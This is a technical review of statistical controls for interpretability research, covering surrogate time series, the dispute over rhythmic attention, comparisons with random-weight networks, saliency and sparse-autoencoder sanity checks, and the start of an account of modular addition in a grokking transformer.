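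This suggests another explanation for the core. Heads in the middle layers may follow slowly changing features, such as the topic, while heads in the early and late layers respond to individual tokens. This pattern would also be learned, and disabling heads that track the topic could easily do a lot of damage, but neither fact would show that the heads integrate information. Harris's comparison between sessions would test this explanation by pairing one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from a different response, which removes any interaction between them. If the middle layers still ranked highest, interaction would not be needed to explain the pattern.

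Shared effects of tokens and position could produce the redundancy. If a head attends evenly to n tokens with unrelated vectors of equal length, the norm of its output falls as 1/√n, as R does for independent phases. As the text grows from 20 to 120 tokens, the output norms of all such heads would fall by a factor of about 2.4. Heads that respond to the same punctuation would also vary together. Subtracting each head's average norm at each position would remove much of the common drift, and a regression on token type could remove much of the remaining shared variation.

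Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. It discards the direction of a head's output, and therefore most of what the head contributes to the residual stream. They also left out the MLPs, which hold a large share of a model's parameters.

Ranking the heads hides the size of the effect, because some heads must rank highest even if all have nearly the same synergy. To compare models, the study also rescaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, so a strong pattern and a very weak one could give the same curve. Reporting synergy in bits, alongside the value from mismatched responses, would show how large the effect is.

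### Is it depth?

A simpler possible explanation for both the lesion and training results is that the middle layers are important for reasons unrelated to synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in those layers, while randomly selected heads are spread across the whole network. The study describes no comparison with random heads from the same layers.

Depth does not obviously explain the lesion results, since the studies that removed middle layers with little loss would suggest the opposite. But those studies used different models and tasks. Depth could also explain the training result, because the redundant half contains mostly early and late heads, and reinforcement learning may work better on middle layers.

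A fair comparison would use a control group with the same number of heads from each layer as the synergistic group, or as many as remain in that layer. The groups should also have similar average norms and autocorrelation. If the synergistic heads still had a larger effect, the measure would identify something that their depth and simpler statistics do not.

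## Which surrogate data test which hypothesis?

Surrogate data serve as a matched control group for a recording. A good surrogate keeps every undisputed feature of the recording and destroys only the claimed effect. If the claim is that two units are synchronised, the surrogates should keep each unit's drift and occasional spikes.

### The logic of the test

Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, describe the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. One of their examples is a series with sudden large bursts, which could suggest a group of neurons that synchronise from time to time. They had in fact generated it with

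x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + noise, s(t) = αx(t)³

where α only sets the scale. Cubing turned ordinary fluctuations into bursts. A surrogate with the same values and the same autocorrelation had bursts too, so the bursts were no evidence of synchronising neurons.

To run a test, a researcher computes some measure for the real series and for B surrogates. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of surrogates at least as extreme as the data) / (B + 1)

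If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is one more draw from the same source as the B surrogates, so it is equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks. The 1 in the numerator counts the real series. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of surrogates can justify. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 surrogates and 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100. At the 5% level, the real series must rank above all 20 surrogates, or above at least 96 of the 100. A 5% threshold corrected for testing 1,000 units would require at least 19,999 surrogates.

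Many papers instead report how many standard deviations the data lie above the surrogates' mean. Schreiber and Schmitz discourage this because it assumes the surrogate values follow a bell curve. For example, the order parameter R of many independent phases follows a Rayleigh distribution, and exceeds its mean by three standard deviations about four times as often as a bell curve would predict. They also warn against choosing the measure by looking at the data, since tuning it to the real series makes the comparison with the surrogates unfair.

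Rejecting a null hypothesis that nobody believes is not very informative. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani, 2026) reconstructed each electrode's signal from the other electrodes. Reconstruction was much worse for surrogates that kept some statistical or spectral properties but disrupted the phases or the order of the samples. But nobody expects nearby electrodes to be unrelated, because volume conduction mixes their signals. A more useful control in the paper left out the nearest electrodes. Reconstruction quality fell, but a substantial part of it remained.

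### How to make surrogates

| Surrogate | Procedure | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time shuffle | Put the samples in random order | The set of values | All order in time |
| Block shuffle | Cut the series into blocks and reorder them | Order within blocks | Order across blocks |
| Circular shift | Cut one series at a random point and swap the pieces | Each series, except at the joins | Alignment between series |
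| Trial shuffle | Pair one signal from one trial with the other signal from a different trial | Each series and its timing within the trial | Alignment specific to one trial |
| Phase randomisation, separate | Take the Fourier transform, randomise the phases in each channel separately, transform back | Each channel's power spectrum | Relations between channels, spikes, bursts |
| Phase randomisation, shared | Add the same random offsets to the phases of every channel | Power spectra and linear correlations between channels | Spikes, bursts, changes in correlation over time |
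| IAAFT | Alternately impose the original spectrum and the original values | The values and, nearly, the spectrum | Other structure in time |
| Tensor maximum entropy | Draw random datasets with matching covariances across units, conditions and times | Those covariances, on average | All further structure |

A full shuffle tests whether the samples are independent. Schreiber and Schmitz consider this hypothesis uninteresting for most time series, and the test would reject it for almost any activation series. A block shuffle keeps short-range correlations but adds a jump wherever two blocks meet, and the block length determines which correlations survive.

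A circular shift changes much less. Its main weakness in a language model is that it also breaks any alignment between two units that comes from position in the text. If both units start high and settle over the first few tokens, shifting one lowers their correlation, and the test can reject the null hypothesis even though neither unit affects the other. The test can also miss real synchrony. When two units have perfectly steady rhythms of the same frequency, a shift only changes their phase difference by a constant, so every surrogate is as synchronised as the data.

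A trial shuffle keeps timing relative to the start of each trial, so it avoids the problem with shared drifts. What it tests depends on whether the stimulus changes between trials. Aru and colleagues note that if every trial has the same stimulus, the response locks several frequency components to the stimulus and therefore to each other. The shuffled trials keep this locking, so comparing the original data with them cannot reveal its source. If each trial is a different text, the shuffle also destroys the units' shared response to particular words, and a significant result may mean only that both units received the same text.

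Phase randomisation works because the power spectrum depends on the size of each Fourier component and not on its phase. With shared offsets, the relations between channels survive too. The cross-spectrum of channels j and k multiplies one component by the complex conjugate of the other, so an offset θ cancels:

X_j e^(iθ) × (X_k e^(iθ))* = X_j X_k*

Stiso, Corsi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in brain-computer interface control evidenced by joint decomposition*, used shared offsets with magnetic recordings from 20 people learning to move a cursor by imagining hand movements. They wanted to know whether changing patterns of connectivity tracked learning, and these surrogates show what fixed correlations alone would produce. Shared offsets cannot test whether two channels are synchronized at all, because the surrogates keep most of the synchrony.

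Researchers use iterative amplitude adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT) surrogates because phase randomisation alone makes a series' values nearly Gaussian, whatever they were originally. An older method, AAFT, rescales the data to a Gaussian distribution, randomises the phases and reverses the rescaling. Schreiber and Schmitz showed in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* that AAFT can lead researchers to detect nonlinearity that is not there. IAAFT gives a shuffled series the original Fourier amplitudes, then replaces its values with the original ones in rank order. The replacement slightly disturbs the amplitudes, so the software repeats both steps until little changes. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* notes that the remaining mismatch can stay above zero but shrinks as the series gets longer. It therefore matters more for 256 tokens than for a long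 brain recording. *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series* (2011) found that AAFT and IAAFT surrogates can also have correlated phases, which leads researchers to miss real nonlinearity.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed tensor maximum entropy surrogates for whole populations of neurons, with the data arranged in a three-way table, or tensor, of neurons by conditions by times. The surrogates are as random as possible given the average covariances across neurons, across conditions and across times. According to the editorial *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, they test whether population structure is an expected result of simpler features of the neurons' responses, and one of the most prominent cases is the rotations in motor cortex.

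Keeping all three covariances matters because real data sets differ in whether they are simplest across neurons or across conditions. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* found the fewest degrees of freedom across neurons in visual cortex, but across conditions in motor cortex. However, the covariances do not specify which neuron is active at which moment. Neurons that peak in a fixed order could therefore give a stronger result than the surrogates, so such a result does not distinguish a self-sustaining circuit from a simple sequence.

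### Does attention have a rhythm?

Psychologists have reported in many studies that attention switches between objects three to eight times a second. In a typical experiment, a flash appears beside one of two objects, and a faint target follows after a variable delay. The researchers average people's accuracy at each delay and compute the spectrum of the resulting short series. They then shuffle the time stamps of the responses many times. If the real amplitude at some frequency exceeds nearly all those from the shuffled data, they conclude that attention is rhythmic.

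Brookshire (2022), in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, objected that the shuffled data have no temporal structure. The test can therefore reject the null hypothesis because of any such structure, including a single rise in accuracy at one delay. Even an aperiodic series often has a convincing spectral peak, because subtracting a fitted line removes its slowest components and leaves a hump at slightly higher frequencies.

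To measure the problem, Brookshire simulated experiments without any rhythm and analysed them with the methods of two influential studies, by Landau and Fries and by Fiebelkorn and colleagues. In one set of simulations, every response was a coin toss. In the others, accuracy followed a white-noise, random-walk or first-order autoregressive (AR(1)) curve that was the same for all trials in an experiment.

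Brookshire also tested two alternatives. The AR surrogate method fits an AR(1) model to the accuracy series and simulates surrogates from it. The "robust estimate", which comes from climate science, compares the spectrum with a fitted AR(1) background. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated experiments in which each method found a rhythm:

| Simulated accuracy | Landau and Fries | Fiebelkorn and colleagues | AR surrogate | Robust estimate |
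|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| White noise | 21.9 | 47.0 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| AR(1) series | 22.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Random walk | 46.0 | 83.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Brookshire reanalysed public data from four studies, which had reported rhythms in 11 of 23 time series of accuracy or similar measures. Neither alternative method found any rhythms in these data.

The original 11 positive results are many more than the one or so expected by chance, so the data probably have some structure in time. But the later absence of positive results is weak evidence against rhythms, because in simulations both alternatives recovered few of the rhythms that were slower than 4 Hz or changed accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

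### The replies

In their reply, *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, Re, Tosato and colleagues, including Landau and Fries, rejected the claim of extreme false-positive rates. They argued that giving every trial and participant the same random curve builds in a real effect, because responses then depend consistently on the time since the flash. The effect became more significant with more trials, which should not happen with noise. When they drew a new curve for each trial or each participant, the false-positive rate fell to around 5%.

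They also found a scaling error in the AR surrogates that allowed accuracies below 0 or above 1. Correcting it raised the method's false-positive rate from 3% to 8% in their simulations. They also simulated a 4 Hz rhythm that changed accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points, which they consider realistic. Both of Brookshire's methods detected it less than half the time.

The two sides agree that the shuffle tests for phase locking to the flash, and Re and colleagues accept that inferring a rhythm requires examining the shape of the whole spectrum. The two sides disagree about whether a random curve shared by all trials counts as noise. It should count as noise when the claim is about rhythm, because the process that produced the curve has no preferred frequency.

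The same situation would be common in a language model. If a researcher averages a unit's activation at each position over 1,000 texts, an effect of position shared across the texts will remain, such as a large change over the first few tokens. Comparing the average with position-shuffled data would then give a highly significant result, and adding texts would increase the significance without making the activation any more rhythmic.

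Harris and Beale tried to make the AR method more sensitive in *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*. They fitted a separate AR(1) model to each participant and tested whether the excess over its surrogates was consistent across people. They found significant rhythms in all three of the Brookshire datasets that suited the method, but they had checked its false-positive rate only with independent curves for each participant. One reviewer suspected that an aperiodic pattern shared across participants would produce many false positives, and eLife rated the evidence as incomplete for this reason. This would be easy to test by simulating such a pattern.

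*Towards improved methods for detecting behavioral rhythms* also considers the AR method too insensitive and outlines another aperiodic surrogate, called APECS. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* argues from five experiments that attention has both rhythmic and aperiodic structure. Whether the rhythm exists is therefore still disputed, but a significant result from a time-shuffle test can't settle it.

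Series length affects whether AR surrogates are adequate, which matters for network activations. Brookshire simulated an experiment with 51 samples (0.85 seconds at 60 samples a second), in which a 4 Hz rhythm has a period of 15 samples. When Brookshire doubled the length to 102 samples, the AR surrogates gave false positives for 22% of random walks, while the robust estimate stayed below 5%. The AR surrogates probably failed because a random walk plus the chance variation of individual responses is not an AR(1) process, and a longer series makes the mismatch easier to detect. An AR(1) model may therefore be inadequate for a series of 256 tokens. Brookshire suggests replacing it with a 1/f^β or more general autoregressive model where appropriate.

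### Why scrambled phases reject too easily

Phase randomisation tests the narrow hypothesis that the data came from a stationary, linear, Gaussian process. A series can violate any of these conditions without containing coupling or a rhythm.

Suppose a unit is active at only one token out of 256, where its activation is 16 standard deviations above the mean. All the Fourier components peak together there and cancel elsewhere. Randomising their phases spreads the same power over the whole text, and the largest value in a typical surrogate is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. Any measure that responds to spikes, including the modulation index, can therefore be higher for the data than for the surrogates. The test then correctly rejects its null hypothesis, but because of the spike rather than an interaction between two rhythms.

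IAAFT would keep the extreme value, but its null hypothesis, as Schreiber and Schmitz define it, covers only a linear Gaussian process observed through a fixed, invertible function. The activation function in GPT-2's MLP units is not invertible, because some pairs of different inputs give the same output. The test could therefore reject the null hypothesis for a unit that only applies its activation function to linear noise.

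Changes over time cause similar problems, because phase-randomised surrogates are stationary. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) says that surrogates for non-stationary data must also preserve the local mean and variance. One method, the truncated Fourier transform, preserves slow drifts by randomising the phases of only the faster components. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) develops a related method that randomises phases within a band. These methods suit a unit whose average level drifts, but they are less helpful for a unit that fluctuates more strongly inside quotations, because the changing strength of fast fluctuations depends on the phases that the methods randomise.

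Aru and colleagues offer a more general rule for cross-frequency coupling. If a slow component controls a fast one, the statistics of the fast component change in the same way during every slow cycle. A surrogate should destroy this repeating change and keep all other nonlinearity and all other changes over time. Since a perfect surrogate is usually impossible, they recommend the one that least distorts the phase and amplitude of each component.

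By this rule, the circular shift is better than phase scrambling or cutting the series into many blocks, because those two methods remove too many of the other changes.

### Adapting surrogates to tokens and layers

In many transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates are far larger at the first token than anywhere else. One such value can dominate a spectrum, so dropping at least the first token before making surrogates is sensible. Fourier methods also treat a series as one period of an endlessly repeating sequence. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* warns that any mismatch between the beginning and the end causes trouble. The mismatch acts as a sudden jump, and phase randomisation spreads the jump's high-frequency power across the surrogate. Trimming a few tokens so that the two ends have similar values and slopes usually helps.

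Short token series also limit the number of useful surrogates. A series of 256 tokens allows 255 circular shifts, but neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result when the activations vary slowly. If values become unrelated only after about ten tokens, there are around 25 distinct shifts. The smallest meaningful p-value is then about 0.04, even with 10,000 surrogates.

The remedy is to use many texts. The researcher averages the measure over, say, 50 texts, then makes each surrogate by shifting each text by a different random amount and averaging again. Each surrogate contains as much data as the original, which Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort found essential for phase-phase coupling.

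Discrete events such as full stops and line breaks are harder to handle because they cause spikes in many units at once. A circular shift moves one unit's spikes away from the other's, so the test can reject its null hypothesis because of punctuation alone. One solution is to write a set of texts that differ in content but have punctuation at the same token positions. Shuffling these texts as trials keeps the shared response to punctuation and destroys only what is specific to each text. If no such texts are available, the researcher can estimate each unit's average response to each type of event, subtract it, make surrogates from the remainder, and add the response back. This method handles only the events the researcher includes, and it assumes that their effects are additive.

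The layer axis needs a different approach because the residual stream is a running total and therefore not stationary. Shuffling its values across layers would destroy the continuity that comes from addition. A better surrogate keeps the starting vector and each layer's update, but gives each update a random sign:

x(ℓ) = x(0) + s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_ℓ u_ℓ

where u is a layer's complete update vector and each s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The surrogate keeps the size of every update, including the growth in later layers, but destroys any consistent relation between the directions of different updates. Applied to the rotations that Fernando and Guitchounts reported, it would show how many turns mere accumulation produces.

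### Choosing one for each claim

| Claim | Suggested surrogate | What could still explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral peak | Series simulated from a fitted aperiodic model | A rhythm in the text, or a poor model of the background |
| Long memory | Series simulated from a fitted short-memory model | Drifts and jumps |
| Synchrony between units | Trial shuffle across texts with matching punctuation | A shared response to the words |
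| Synchrony that changes over time | Phase randomisation with shared offsets | Bursts and changes in variance |
| Phase-amplitude coupling | Circular shift of the amplitude series | Spikes and harmonics |
| Phase-phase coupling | Circular shift of one phase series, with R computed for each surrogate | Harmonics |
| Rotation across conditions | Tensor maximum entropy | Units that peak in a fixed order |
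| Rotation across layers | Updates with random signs | Any other consistent relation between updates |

Testing the first two claims requires surrogates simulated from a model, because phase randomisation preserves the power spectrum and therefore the peak or long memory being tested. Schreiber and Schmitz generally prefer to rearrange the data because fitting a model involves difficult choices. Here a researcher has to choose a model, and the conclusion depends on how suitable it is. Trying several aperiodic models and reporting the largest p-value can reduce the risk of a false finding due to a poor model.

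No satisfactory surrogate exists for coupling within a single unit. A circular shift breaks the alignment between the fast amplitude and the slow phase, whether an interaction, a spike or the shape of a wave caused it. A surrogate that kept the spikes and the shape of the wave would also keep the apparent coupling. Reviewers of the study by Scheffer-Teixeira and Tort said it was an open problem to find a measure of phase-phase coupling that doesn't falsely detect it in white noise or an asymmetrical wave. Aru and colleagues suggest calling such results "cross-frequency correlation" unless other evidence demonstrates an interaction.

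When two units respond to the same words, surrogate data also can't show whether their synchrony comes partly from communication between them, because no rearrangement of the recordings removes the communication while preserving the shared response. In a neural network, a researcher can test for communication by replacing the earlier unit's output with its output on another text, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the later unit's activation changes.

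## What do the same analyses find in an untrained network?

Surrogate data alter only the recording. With an artificial network, a researcher can also replace the learned weights with random ones, feed in the same text, and repeat the whole analysis. Any result that still appears in the untrained network did not require learning. Neuroscientists cannot run the same test on a brain, because they cannot remove everything it has learned while keeping its anatomy.

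### A dead fish and a random network

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found spots in the fish whose signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes in a scan separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some passed by chance. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem.

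*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for an analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, a small language model, with every weight random, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. The activations at each layer are averaged over the tokens and reduced to principal components, and each component is correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations have p < 0.05 without a correction for multiple comparisons. According to the revised text of November 2026, the correction was omitted deliberately, and these correlations would probably not survive it.

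The paper also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the same random network. It predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, and no correction for multiple tests would explain this away, because the information is really there. Even a random network gives each word w its own vector e_w. Ignoring the layers above, the average over a sentence of n tokens is

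x = Σ (n_w / n) e_w

where n_w counts how often the word occurs. Random vectors with hundreds of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so a probe can pick out individual words, adding points for "wonderful" and subtracting them for "terrible". The salmon's result was an artefact. The probe's result is closer to an inherited pattern, since the sentiment was already in the words.

### A hundred random networks

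The paper's remedy is to run the analysis on the trained network and on 100 random copies, then compute the same Monte Carlo p-value as for surrogate data. It reports three tests:

| What the probe predicts | Model | What is random | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | All weights | Better at every layer | No layer significantly better |
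| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All weights | Better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | All weights except the embeddings | Much better, even in the embeddings | Better in the final layers |

According to the paper, the other BERT layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already available from the identity of the word and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add.

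Even the sentiment result does not rule out some learning. The trained network's advantage over the random copies rose clearly in later layers, although it was not significant at any of them. A single test for a trend across layers might have detected this rise.

In the Pythia test, the learned embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in location (R² ≈ 0.45). Random layers reduced R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones. The difference in the final layers was still about 25 standard deviations, because R² barely varied across the random copies.

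Random networks take little compute because they need no training, yet studies often use very few. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small GPT-2 models on children's stories or on four kinds of computer code, and measured how well their activations predicted people's brain responses to language. On one set of sentences, the average correlation was 0.122 for the story models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for three random networks, so training on code added almost nothing. On another dataset, all three groups scored about 0.17.

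All five story models beat all three random networks on the first dataset, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, because three networks are too few to estimate how much random ones vary. The limit is even stricter for someone studying a single released model, since ranking it against three random networks can't give a p-value below 0.25.

Whether training helps can also depend on the dataset. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) found that pretrained weights beat random ones by 10.2 percentage points on one set of EEG recordings, but that random weights did better on a second set.

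### Saliency maps

Image researchers had the same problem years earlier with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of the classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output down to the input. Maps of the plain gradient (how much a small change in each pixel would change the score) changed as the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, did not change even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

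Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. But anyone judging by eye would have missed that the signs of the values changed and that their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned no general relation between digits and labels.

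Later papers disputed what failing these tests means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a method may outline the bird for both a trained network and a random one, and that outline may be a reasonable explanation for the trained network, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

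Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise would get an excellent score on such checks, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the classification, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. They also showed that randomisation can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past each layer, much as the residual stream does in a transformer. When they randomised a single layer, the scores for the 1,000 image classes remained significantly correlated with the original ones.

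A spectrum estimated from 256 tokens is noisy, so it will differ between a trained and an untrained network even if neither has a rhythm. Comparing the trained network with one random network is therefore not enough. Its result has to lie outside the range that many random networks produce.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then use a language model to describe the texts that activate each feature. A feature gets a high interpretability score if a model can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

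Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. They scored the interpretability of 100 features from each SAE. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, particularly for the largest models. Scores were near chance in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence.

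The control suggests that random models score so well because an SAE can find features for individual tokens, as long as each token has a consistent vector, and these features are easy to describe. For example, one feature in a random Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "small". Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but in random ones it was usually lower and did not increase. This measure therefore showed a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability score had not.

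Earlier work found clear differences between trained and random networks for a one-layer language model and for models of chess games, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap between the two in their smaller models. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had high interpretability scores in a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not reappear when they retrained the SAE from a different starting point. In layer 7 of the trained model, a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing. Checking whether features reappear is therefore a useful second test, though it would not rule out a pattern that the architecture produces every time.

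*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), on identifying concepts from single features (0.69 versus 0.72) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 versus 0.72). However, one of the most successful baselines let each direction move up to 37° from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8). That is far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to the starting point, so this baseline could still learn a good deal.

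Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. The data came from 3,200 known features with realistic differences in frequency. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained 71% of the variance.

### Which null answers which question?

Making all the weights random is only one option. Others remove less, and so test narrower claims:

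| Null | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reinitialise all weights | Architecture and text | Does the pattern require any learning? |
| Reinitialise all but the embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | Do the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| Reinitialise one block | All other weights | Does the pattern depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotate the activations randomly | Distances and angles between activation vectors | Does the pattern belong to particular units? |
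| Use an early checkpoint | Architecture, text and some learning | When does the pattern appear in training? |
| Shuffle the probe's labels | The activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Train on shuffled labels or other data | Architecture and training method | Does the pattern depend on what the network was trained to do? |

Only the last of these takes much computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of the others require at most one pass through the model.

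Reinitialising one block of a language model doesn't change the activations in earlier layers if the text is fixed. Later layers still receive the other contributions to the residual stream, but the reinitialised block's contribution is unlike any they received in training. If a rhythm disappears from the later layers, the block may have produced it, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the later layers that produced it.

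A random rotation multiplies the activation vector at every token by the same matrix Q, which preserves lengths. The Fourier transform is linear, so it turns X(f), the vector of all coordinates' components at frequency f, into QX(f), and

‖QX(f)‖² = ‖X(f)‖²

Rotation doesn't change the total power at each frequency or the time courses of the principal components, so it is useless as a null for either. It does test claims about individual units. If one of 1,024 coordinates has a strong rhythm, rotation spreads that rhythm over all of them, each with about a thousandth of the original power. Applying the same rotation at every layer would also test whether the continuity that Fernando and Guitchounts found is specific to the original coordinates.

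Early checkpoints show whether a pattern develops. The synergistic core, for example, was absent at the start of Pythia-1B's training. But checkpoints from one run are not independent networks, so their number can't be used as the sample size for a p-value.

Shuffling the probe's labels is the weakest of these tests for a claim about learning. The random BERT would pass it, because its activations really are related to sentiment.

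### How random networks differ from trained ones

Training changes more than the pattern a researcher is studying. In Pythia, Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the actual starting weights did. They suspect the size of the weights is responsible. Larger weights also make attention heads more selective, which changes the spectrum of their output.

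Trained and random networks also differ in smoothness, though not in a consistent direction. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes a network's function less smooth. Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia stretch small disturbances more, which suggests the opposite, although the networks and measures are different. In Parra's random networks, activations varied along about 83 effective dimensions in the first block and 62 in the last, but after training on stories they varied along about 26 at most. A measure that depends on any of these properties can separate trained from random networks without detecting the pattern it is supposed to detect.

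The opposite error is to attribute an effect of the architecture to learning. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) computed spectra over token positions in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The spectrum was fairly flat for the word embeddings. In deeper layers, nearby positions were more correlated, which means more power at low frequencies. The paper uses this redundancy to compress the sequence, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the redundancy comes from training or the architecture. Showing that it was learned would require a comparison with an untrained network.

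In Farid's untrained GPT-2, the token vectors became more aligned with depth, which suggests that spectral analysis of an untrained network might find more power at zero frequency in later layers. For vectors of equal length, the share of power at zero frequency is the square of the alignment, so it rose from about 4% to 64% over the twelve layers. Subtracting each coordinate's mean over the tokens would remove this component, but not the slow variation that comes from averaging over earlier tokens.

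A claim that training changes an existing spectrum would be better supported. *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) makes this kind of claim, concluding that the transformer architecture already supports a range of relaxation times (how long disturbances take to die away) and that learning changes the weight of each.

Even a clear difference from every random network does not show that the model uses the pattern. Training might make a unit respond more strongly to full stops, which would give it a taller spectral peak even if later layers did not use the unit's output.

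### Applying the test to rhythms and coupling

Full reinitialisation is the best first control for a spectral or coupling claim, because it keeps the text and the architecture, the two main sources of inherited patterns. If the trained network shows a stronger effect than this control, reinitialising everything except the embeddings can show whether the trained layers contribute. Both controls should use random weights that match the trained ones in magnitude, and ideally the original initialisation distribution as well.

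The trained and untrained networks have to process the same text. Ugail and Howard recorded GPT-2-medium while it generated text, but a copy with random weights would generate gibberish. The fair comparison is to save the 256 tokens that the trained model wrote, feed them to the trained model and to 100 copies with random weights, and put all 101 recordings through the same filter and calculation of M.

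Individual units in the trained model have no counterparts in the random copies, so the researcher should compare a summary of the whole network, such as its tallest spectral peak relative to the background. This also addresses the multiple comparisons problem shown by the dead salmon fMRI study. The tallest of 24,576 peaks in the trained model is compared with the tallest of 24,576 in each random copy, so every network has the same number of chances to produce a false positive.

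Failing the test doesn't make a rhythm useless, since the HiPPO agents relied on oscillations that were present from initialisation.

Signal surrogates are still necessary alongside random networks, because the two kinds of null detect different errors. If two units respond to every full stop, a circular-shift test finds significant synchrony, but random networks would show the same synchrony. If training only made the output norms of two independent heads vary more smoothly, their apparent synergy would rise from zero towards the 2.4 bits calculated earlier for smooth but unrelated signals. The trained network would then show more apparent synergy than every random one, but pairing norms from different texts would reveal the error.

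The two nulls also work together. For each network, trained or random, the researcher can compute

excess = measure on the recording − average measure on its surrogates

and then rank the trained network's excess among those of the 100 random copies. The subtraction removes much of what the analysis produces from each network's own smoothness and amplitude, and the ranking tests whether learning increased the remainder.

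## When has a spectral finding turned out to be a real mechanism?

Showing that a model uses a pattern requires an intervention as well as comparisons with surrogate data and random networks. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where they compute the spectrum over the value of a number instead of over tokens, layers or training steps. They give the network the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, then compute the spectrum of its activations in that order, in cycles per number. For example, a unit that distinguishes even from odd numbers has a period of 2.

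### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 after 112 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it solved the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

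The spectrum of the learned number vectors had substantial power at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of them, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. Each number therefore has a position on five circles, which the network stores as cosines and sines. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds two numbers by adding their angles:

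cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

where w = 2πk/113 for a wave with k cycles. The same identities work on an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30°. To add 8 and 7, start from their angles, 240° and 210°:

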